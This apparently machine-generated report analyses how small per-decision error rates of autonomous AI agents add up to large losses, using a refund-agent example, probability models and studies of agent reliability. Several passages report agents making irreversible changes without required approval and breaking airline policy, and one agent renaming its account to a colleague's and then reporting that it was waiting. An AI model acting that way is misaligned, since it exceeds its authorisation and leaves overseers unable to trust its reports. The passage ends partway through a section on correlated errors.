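# Cumulative Risk from Many Autonomous AI Decisions with Small Error Rates

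## What counts as a decision, an error and a loss

The cumulative risk of an automated system is the total harm its decisions may do over a given period, whether that period is average or bad. It has become a pressing subject because companies now let AI systems take many small actions, such as paying refunds or changing bookings, without asking anyone first. Each action can do only a little harm, but even a system that is rarely wrong will make many errors if it takes enough actions.

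In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that makes 20,000 refund decisions a day, with each refund capped at $100. The agent gets 0.1% of these decisions wrong, and a wrong decision costs $40 on average. That comes to 20 wrong decisions and an expected loss of $800 a day, or about $292,000 a year.

The numbers are made up, but the scale is plausible. Amazon Web Services has just launched customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). OODA Loop reported in 2025 that the chief executive of the payments company Klarna said its agent handled about 1.3 million errands a month. That is about 43,000 a day, though many may only involve answering a question.

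### Agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It produces only text, but it can act when developers connect it to tools, which are functions that other software carries out, such as looking up an order or sending money. The model makes a tool call by writing the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. The surrounding software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such systems in a simulated shop, where the call for a return takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. The model there has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's data, and a written policy to follow.

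In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and noted that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. The tool-based definition is close to the one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It is practical because tool calls leave a record and so can be counted.

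A decision is one choice by an agent that takes effect. Paying a refund is a decision, but a tool call that only looks up an order is not, because it changes nothing for anybody. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated customers, counts a decision only when the assistant runs the tool, so approving a request in words is not enough.

That rule is easy to apply but a little too narrow. A refusal also takes effect, since a customer who should have received $40 and got nothing has lost $40 even though no tool ran. A promise can also be binding. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund far above what the support agent may offer, and one of the wrong replies is to promise it. That reply moves no money, but if the shop later honours the promise, the reply was a decision, and a limit inside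 the refund tool would not have stopped it.

The other quantities are as follows.

- Volume (n) is the number of decisions in a stated period: 20,000 a day.
- The error rate (p) is the share of decisions that are wrong, for a stated kind of case and a stated definition of wrong. Here it is 0.1%, before anyone checks the agent's work.
- Loss per error is the harm one wrong decision does, in money or another stated unit. The $40 average includes money that customers should have received and didn't, so the shop does not bear all of it.
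- Access is the data, tools and permissions an agent can use: the order records, and a refund tool that pays no more than $100.
- Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving each decision. The refund agent has full autonomy.

An average loss can hide large differences between errors. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents that could change business databases. The study recorded task failures separately from damage, and counted as damage only irreversible changes outside what the task authorised. A refund agent that gives up and asks the customer to phone has failed, but may have wasted only a few minutes. The $40 is an average over errors like that and errors that cost the full $100.

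### Access and autonomy vary separately

An agent's access to tools is different from its autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse because granting more of either looks like trusting the agent more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two agents. One can use only a calculator but does large numbers of calculations in the background, unsupervised. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user what to do.

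Like the calculator, the refund agent has narrow access and full autonomy. The shop could raise the cap to $5,000 and have a clerk approve every payment, which would widen the agent's access and remove its autonomy. Or it could keep the cap at $100 and send anything above $50 to a clerk, which would reduce the agent's autonomy and leave its access unchanged.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the OWASP security project's list of top risks for applications built on language models, makes the same separation. It describes an assistant that should only summarise a person's email but can also send it. The developer can remove the sending function or restrict the assistant to read-only access, neither of which changes its autonomy, or can reduce its autonomy by requiring the user to press "send".

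In actual use, agents' actions vary in both autonomy and risk. Anthropic had a model score nearly a million tool calls for each, out of 10. Routine checks of computer systems' health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and risk is not quite the same as access, but an agent paying small refunds unsupervised would probably score close to the system checks.

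### When is a decision wrong?

An agent's error rate depends on what counts as a wrong decision. In the example, where the rate is 0.1%, a decision is wrong if it breaks the shop's written policy or if it departs from a customer's request that the policy allowed the agent to grant. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a new one. The policy permits either a refund or a replacement for damaged goods, and the agent refunds the $60. The refund follows the policy, but it counts as an error because the customer asked for a replacement and still has no working kettle. If 15 of the day's 20 wrong decisions are of this kind, the error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.025% if only policy violations counted.

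Real measurements can differ by far more than this. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations, using the now dated GPT-4.1 and its smaller version as agents, and scored each conversation in several ways. A check of the final database state against the expected one failed 46.6% of the conversations, while a language model judging the transcripts failed only about 4%. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, so random noise does not explain the gap. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

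Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations. They found 52 in which the agent had mishandled the request, 37 in which it had broken the policy, and 53 in which it was wrong about whether to change any data. This gives three different error counts for the same conversations. The rates are not typical, since Im picked the 120 partly because the automatic methods disagreed on them. On whether the agent had mishandled the request, the database comparison agreed with the human labels an estimated 82% of the time, and the judge an estimated 58%. On whether the agent had followed the policy, the two people at first agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

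Sometimes the answer key or the scoring program is wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a tax test whose reference program did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction came out negative. Applying it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In another test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million.

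A written policy may also fail to settle what the right answer is. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the rules behind a set of simulated airline tasks. Passengers on the cheapest fare may upgrade their cabin, and passengers on other fares may change their flight, but the rules don't specify whether a passenger on the cheapest fare may upgrade in order to change flights. Gaps like this affected 7 of the 50 tasks, and leaving those tasks out raises GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%. If the right answer is doubtful in even 1% of cases, a shop trying to establish an error rate of 0.1% will have ten doubtful cases for every error.

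The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Without extra safeguards, Im's agents changed data when they should have changed nothing in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones. The overall figure of 11.1% mostly reflects the test's mix of 50 airline tasks and 40 retail ones. With one airline task for every nine retail tasks, it would have been under 3%.

The refund agent's 0.1% could also be an average of different error rates. Each day, it might make 4 errors on 19,000 routine returns and 16 on 1,000 disputed ones. If disputed returns double after Christmas and the total stays at 20,000, daily errors rise from 20 to about 36, even though the agent hasn't changed.

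### The argument from volume

It is tempting to take comfort from the $100 cap, since the agent can never pay out more than that at a time. The argument against taking much comfort from it has four premises:

1. Every agent makes wrong decisions sometimes.
2. The volume of decisions is large.
3. Limited access caps the loss per error, but not the number of errors.
4. Some errors are neither caught nor reversed.

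Expected loss grows with the number of decisions, even for a bounded-access agent, whose permissions limit what any single decision can affect.

The argument's premises concern agents' erroneous or unintended actions, so they don't require an attacker. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, separates such actions from misuse by malicious people. Two causes of error come up repeatedly. Hallucination is when an agent states or acts on something that its inputs and the facts do not support, such as a receipt the customer never sent. Misread intent is when it acts on a wrong idea of what the user wanted or had authorised, as with the kettle.

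The evidence that all agents err is about as good as one could expect for such a broad claim. Khurdi tested nine models from six families on tasks designed to expose damage. One task required a review board's approval before an irreversible change, and models from every family sometimes made the change without approval, at rates from 1 in 16 runs to 12 in 16. Newer models have since appeared, and these results don't give an error rate for refunds, but they do make an error rate of exactly zero hard to believe.

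People usually deploy an agent because there are many decisions to make, but that volume also makes checking laborious. At one minute per decision, reviewing 20,000 refunds would occupy about 42 clerks for an eight-hour shift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as a risk factor that agents act faster, and at a greater scale, than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise.

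The premise about access holds for caps on amounts. Halving the cap to $50 halves the maximum loss from any one payment, but a model that misjudges one case in a thousand still misjudges 20 a day. The premise doesn't hold for every limit on access, because an agent with no refund tool makes no wrong payments. OWASP recommends rate limits to reduce the number of undesirable actions in a given period, but these restrict volume rather than access.

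The premise most open to challenge is that nobody catches or reverses the errors. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible and that 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, though it thinks the 73% is probably too high. However, nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people can test and review the work before release. Even when an error is reversible, someone has to notice it before it can be reversed.

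Often nobody notices the error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for an action that appears to succeed, so that neither the agent nor any later check raises an alert. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a low-cost agent on simulated airline tasks and found that 78% of its observed failures left the records in a wrong state with no error message from any tool. Customers who are refunded too little probably complain more often than those who are refunded too much. Even when the shop notices an overpayment, the money is already in someone else's account, and the shop cannot take it back on its own authority.

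If all four premises hold, a shop that doubles its volume to 40,000 decisions a day, with the same error rate and loss per error, should expect to lose $1,600 a day instead of $800. The expected loss is still 4 cents per decision, which a shop might reasonably accept if its clerks cost more or make more mistakes. The $800 is an average, and how much the shop loses on a bad day depends on whether the errors arrive separately or together.

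## How errors add up when decisions are independent

Errors are independent when one error does not change the chance of another. If the refund agent's errors are independent, a mistake on one return makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Real agents' errors differ from this in important ways, but the independent case is the simplest to calculate and provides a baseline.

People often say that small errors "compound", but they use the word for at least three different calculations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. He was talking about an AI system working through a long plan, where one bad step can spoil everything after it. If an agent instead issues 5,000 separate refunds with a 1% error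 rate, it should produce about 50 bad refunds and 4,950 good ones.

### Three calculations behind one word

The expected number of errors in n decisions, each with error rate p, is np. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, each decision adds p to the count on average, and the average total is the sum of these averages. For the refund agent, this gives 20,000 × 0.001 = 20 expected errors a day, which account for the shop's expected loss of $800. Adding averages doesn't require independence, so these figures would hold even if errors tended to occur together.

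If each decision has probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, the probabilities of being right multiply, so n decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 refunds with an error rate of 0.1%, 0.999^1000 is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The chance is below 100% even though the agent averages one error per 1,000 refunds, because some batches of 1,000 have two or more errors and others have none.

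The refund agent makes 1,000 decisions in 72 minutes if its work is spread evenly over the day and night. Over a full day, the chance that it makes no errors is about two in a billion. At that point the calculation is no longer informative, because an agent with ten times the error rate would also be almost certain to make an error. Calculating the chance of at least one error is more useful when a single error would be intolerable, such as publishing a patient's medical records, than when a shop is deciding how much money to set aside for errors.

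Hassabis's calculation concerns a task that succeeds only if all N steps are right, which has probability (1 − p)^N. This is also the chance of making no errors in N separate decisions, but an error does more damage here because one wrong step fails the whole task, while one wrong refund doesn't affect the other 19,999. If each step is 99% reliable, a 68-step task succeeds 50.5% of the time and a 69-step task just under 50%. At 5,000 steps, the chance of success is effectively zero. The formula assumes that errors are never corrected, so an agent that notices a failed search and repeats it will do better.

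A single refund can also be a chain of steps. Suppose the agent has to read the request, find the order, check the policy, choose the amount and call the refund tool. For the refund to be right 99.9% of the time, each of the five steps must be right about 99.98% of the time. If each step were only 99.9% reliable, about 0.5% of refunds would be wrong, and the shop would lose about $4,000 a day instead of $800. The chain formula gives the error rate p for each refund, and the losses from separate refunds add up.

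The table shows all three quantities at an error rate of 0.1%, taken per decision for separate decisions and per step for a chain.

| Decisions or steps | Expected errors | Expected loss if decisions are separate | Chance of at least one error | Chance that a chain of this length succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | $0.40 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | $4 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | $40 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
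| 5,000 | 5 | $200 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 20 | $800 | almost 100% | about 2 in a billion |

Expected loss grows linearly, by four cents per refund, and only the chain's chance of success falls exponentially. Warning a shop that its refund errors will compound like interest is therefore misleading, although the total loss can still become large over many refunds.

### How much one day differs from another

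An average of 20 errors a day doesn't mean 20 errors every day. The exact chance of k errors in n independent decisions is the number of ways to choose which k are wrong, multiplied by p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). When n is large and p is small, two approximations make this much simpler. The number of ways to choose the k errors is close to n^k / k!, and (1 − p)^(n − k) is close to e^(−np). Writing λ for np, the chance of k errors becomes

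e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

This is the Poisson approximation. It depends on n and p only through their product, so 20,000 decisions at a 0.1% error rate and 200,000 at 0.01% give almost the same distribution of daily error counts. With k = 0 and λ = 1, it gives a 36.8% chance of no errors, which matches the exact figure for 1,000 refunds to three digits.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the refund agent's daily errors have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The shop should see 30 or more errors on about eight days a year, and 40 or more about once in fifty years. If the shop saw 40 errors in one day during the first month, it would have good reason to suspect that the error rate had risen or that the errors were not independent.

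Over longer periods, the total becomes more predictable in relative terms. The standard deviation is 22% of the average for a single day but only 1.2% for a year. Over a year, the shop should expect 7,300 errors, give or take about 85. If every error cost exactly $40, a yearly budget of $292,000 would usually be right to within a few thousand dollars. High volume therefore helps when errors are independent, because it turns an uncertain loss into a nearly fixed running cost.

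### When a few errors cost most of the money

Errors do not all cost the same, so the total loss is a sum of a random number of random amounts:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_K

Here K is the number of errors in the period and each X is the loss from one of them. Insurers use this model for claims, and Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models* derives the average and variance of the total loss. It assumes that the losses are independent draws from the same distribution and that their sizes are independent of the number of errors. If K follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the average total loss is λE(X), the expected number of errors times the average loss per error.

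The variance has two sources. The loss differs from one error to the next, which contributes λ times the variance of X, and the number of errors differs from one day to the next, which contributes λ times the square of the average loss. The sum is λE(X²). Because the losses are squared, large ones affect the variance far more than the average.

If every refund error costs exactly $40, the standard deviation of the daily loss is about $179. If instead 60% of errors cost nothing and 40% cost the full $100, the average loss is still $800 a day, but the standard deviation rises to about $283. This is the highest standard deviation possible when the average error costs $40 and no error can cost more than $100.

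Suppose there were no $100 cap, and one error in 1,000 sent $50,000 to a business customer while the rest still cost $40. An error that large would happen about once every 50 days. The expected loss would rise from $800 to about $1,800 a day, with more than half of it coming from one decision in a million. The standard deviation would rise to about $7,100. The shop could easily miss this at first, because about 55% of 30-day periods would contain no large error, and losses in those periods would average about $800 a day.

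An average should therefore be accompanied by a measure of the worst outcomes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) proposes insurance premiums for agents that combine a marked-up expected loss with a charge proportional to the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. If every error costs $40, the refund agent's losses on its worst 5% of days average about $1,190. In the version without a cap, they average about $21,000, even though the average across all days is only a little more than twice as high.

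The same study illustrates how much the loss can depend on where an agent works. In its simulated portfolio, a flat premium for an agent product would make low-exposure customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial companies would underpay by up to $55,000. These amounts come from assumptions about what customers have at stake. No histories of agent insurance claims exist yet, so it is hard to say how common very large losses are.

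*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety score on a similar product, the chance that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Leaving it out seems right, but the paper's severity scale counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. In the example without a cap, the large error costs 1,250 times as much as an ordinary one. Such a narrow scale may be good enough for comparing agents, but it could badly understate a company's potential losses.

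### A better agent can make more errors in total

The expected number of errors is np, so it can rise even when p falls, if n grows enough. Suppose the shop installs an improved agent that is wrong only 0.05% of the time, and then triples the volume to 60,000 decisions a day. Expected errors rise from 20 to 30 a day, and the expected loss rises from $800 to $1,200. In general, the total rises whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. This could realistically happen, because a lower error rate is one of the main reasons to give an agent more work.

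Whether the shop is worse off depends on who, if anyone, used to make the extra 40,000 decisions. If clerks made them and were wrong 0.1% of the time, the clerks and the old agent together made 60 errors a day, and the change halved that number. If nobody made them, the shop has to weigh the ten extra errors a day against whatever it gains from the new decisions. In both cases, the expected loss per decision fell from four cents to two.

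### The test of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are probably the best-known example of a modest error rate multiplied by an enormous volume. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure their accuracy, and The Star reprinted its report as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved the summaries from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of accurate overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

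The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI published in 2024. Oumi collected the overviews automatically, had a language model compare each one with the known answer, and checked a small sample of its verdicts by hand. When a search produced no overview, the program retried several times. The 91% applies only to the overviews that Oumi could assess.

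The newspaper scaled this up using Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, which comes from internal data from January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). If 9% of 5 trillion searches gave a wrong answer, there would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. This estimate fits the newspaper's "tens of millions" an hour, but it assumes that every search shows an overview.

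Many searches don't show an AI overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. At that share and the same 9% error rate, the total falls to about 62 billion wrong answers a year, or 7 million an hour. But trending searches aren't typical, as about half of these were about sports. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches worded as questions but only 9.5% of the others, so the true share depends heavily on how people word their searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that 50% of searches show an overview, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year.

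The error rate is harder to correct than the volume. SimpleQA's question writers tried each question on OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one of four answers was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The set also overrepresents some topics, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleQA Verified*). Ordinary factual searches are probably easier on average, which would make 9% too high for them. That rate could still be too low for searches about medical symptoms or breaking news, which SimpleQA doesn't cover.

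Google disputes the result. Ned Adriance, a spokesperson, said that the study "has serious holes" and doesn't reflect what people search for, and the company objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. If each of those faults had caused Oumi to mark a correct overview as wrong, the true error rate on the test would be about 6% instead of 9%. There would then be a third fewer wrong answers, but still billions a year.

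Oumi replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it are within about three percentage points of each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores are close partly as a result of Google making the corrected test harder. When Haas and colleagues built that version, resolving conflicting sources and allowing reasonable ranges for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then removed questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. Both tests also measure what a model can recall without searching, while an overview draws on web pages.

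The size of the error rate also depends on what counts as one error, as it did for the refund agent. Oumi's 91% measures only whether an overview answered the question correctly. In a separate check, Oumi compared each claim in the overviews with the cited passages and found support for only 67%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews with the full text of the cited pages and found support for 89%. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and gave no support for a further 7.0%. An average overview contains about 13 claims. If contradictions occurred independently, about 30% of overviews (1 − 0.973^13) would contain at least one. Many of these contradictions would concern side details, and a claim can contradict its source and still be true, but a rate below 3% per claim can still mean a much higher rate per overview.

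Higher volume can also offset an improvement in accuracy like the one from 85% to 91%. The error rate fell from 15% to 9%, so the number of wrong answers would have stayed the same if Google had shown about 1.7 times as many overviews in February as in October. It is unclear whether it did, but overviews have expanded quickly over a longer period. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite research showing that they spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

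A large number of wrong answers does not by itself show that people would be better off without AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the test did not compare the feature with ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes.

Finally, unlike an agent, an overview only provides an answer. It moves no money and changes no records, and a reader can ignore it. The Star describes a man in Toronto who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview saying there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A news headline about the death appeared directly beneath it, so the error probably confused him only for a moment. Other wrong answers may do real harm, but the test did not measure this, so there is no figure like the refund agent's $40 to multiply by the billions of errors.

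## When errors are not independent

The refund agent's standard deviation of 4.5 errors a day is based on the assumption that its errors are independent. But a mistake early in a task can lead to more mistakes later in that task, which affects how often a refund goes wrong. A single flaw can also spoil many separate tasks. This can cluster errors without changing that rate, so that the cost is concentrated in occasional very bad days instead of being spread fairly evenly.

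### The half-life model and its correction

An agent's hazard is the chance that it fails in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, the agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the chain formula, (1 − p)^N, with minutes in place of steps.

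The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in 2025 because it fitted data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and summarises each agent by its 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant hazard would make sense if longer tasks simply contained more subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

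In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task. The chance of getting through a task of length t is then

e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls if κ is below 1, rises if κ is above 1, and stays constant if κ is 1, which gives the half-life model. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model.

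Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts κ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply when the 50% horizon is one hour.

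| Task length | Half-life model (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

When the hazard falls over time, the agent does better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. The difference is largest where the required reliability is high. Under the half-life model, this agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but with κ at 0.6, the limit is about three seconds.

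Even that figure is uncertain. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, but calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain". A refund is a short task that should succeed 99.9% of the time, so it falls in the range where the two curves differ most. A shop therefore can't work out its agent's error rate on refunds from a published horizon and has to measure it directly.

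The curve may also not describe what happens during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data on many tasks cannot distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from differences between the tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. Across all tasks, the agent would seem to have a 55% chance of failing in the first hour but, if it survived that hour, only a 21% chance of failing in the second. Its hazard is constant on both kinds of task, but after an hour nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones.

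This objection seems right, and Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. It doesn't change the predicted success rates in the table, at least for tasks like METR's, but it undermines the idea that an agent becomes safer the longer it has run without trouble.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Testing whether one error causes another requires changing an agent's past while keeping everything else the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) did this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Language models were given a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by comparing the new total with the model's own previous total, so an error on turn 5 did not automatically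 make turn 6 wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the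 most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning before answering removed it. Versions of Qwen3 that reason first kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now usually reason before they act, so the effect may be weaker in current agents than in most of the models tested. However, the test of reasoning models covered only one model family and one kind of addition, which is too narrow to conclude that the effect has gone.

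Evidence from more realistic tasks points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Edits are more likely to fail on difficult files, so some of that gap would exist even if errors had no effect on later ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing where to place the errors.

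Whether a refund agent's errors are independent depends largely on how the shop sets it up. If every refund starts a new conversation, a mistake on one customer's case never enters the text that the model reads for the next. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve it. If a shop ran a whole day's refunds through one long conversation, or let the agent keep notes on past cases, an early mistake could affect later cases.

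### Recovery

An error need not ruin a task if the agent notices it in time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that did not notice. It was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

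Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. In their example, q is 3% and b is 5%.

If the agent never recovers (r = 0), about 11% of runs are still going after 100 steps, and more than half of those are contaminated. If r is 25%, about 64% are still going. A contaminated run is then five times as likely to recover as to fail, since its failure rate is 5%, so each error has a one-in-six chance of being fatal. The agent makes roughly three errors in 100 steps, which gives about half a fatal error per run. By the Poisson approximation, the chance of no fatal error is about e^(−0.5), or 61%, close to the exact figure.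 Without any recovery, the agent would need to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.6% to do equally well.

These probabilities are invented, and how often real agents recover is much less clear. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate 95 failed runs from two public collections. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but still relied on the same false assumption, so the problem recurred in another form.

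All 95 runs had failed, however, so the lack of full recoveries is unsurprising. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so it can't be used to estimate r. It does suggest that when recovery fails, the agent has often overlooked evidence it already had. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after going back.

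An agent also has limited time to recover from an error. A refund agent that has misread an order number can correct the mistake without consequence until it runs the payment tool. After that, correcting it means asking a customer to return money.

### A million steps without an error

When errors on repeated attempts at the same step are independent, voting can remove almost all of them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,050 errors.

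The researchers made a new call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. In each call, they gave the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

To see why this works, suppose that the model is wrong with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the wrong answer wins with probability

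p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At an error rate of 0.1% and a required lead of three votes, the chance that a wrong move wins the vote is about one in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of at least one wrong move is about 0.1%. A lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move on average. Longer tasks need a larger lead, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical.

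The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but the puzzle suited the method in several ways. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each step was small and had a fixed format, so two correct answers would match exactly. For voting to work, the right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some step, voting until one answer leads by three raises the chance of error on that step to 77%.

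Voting also requires errors on repeated attempts to be independent, and this was only roughly true. Meyerson and colleagues looked for steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two at most, but there were many more when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Such answers were wrong more often, so they discarded any that were misformatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Even then, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

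A refund agent could vote in the same way before it pays, using three or more model calls per refund. If all its errors were random slips, voting would cut them from 20 a day to almost none. But if the agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, it will probably misread it in every vote. The errors that survive voting would then mostly have common causes, each of which can affect thousands of refunds.

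### One cause, many refunds

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent's instructions. Every customer who asks for a refund after 20 days now gets the wrong decision, and all these errors have one cause. The expected number of errors is still np. If p averages 0.1% over good and bad days, the shop still expects 20 errors a day on average, but the daily count varies more than it would if the errors were independent.

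The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of decisions. Each decision has variance p(1 − p). If every pair has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p), and the total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20,000 refunds and a correlation of 0.01, the factor in square brackets is about 201. The variance rises from about 20 to about 4,016, and the standard deviation from about 4.5 errors a day to about 63.

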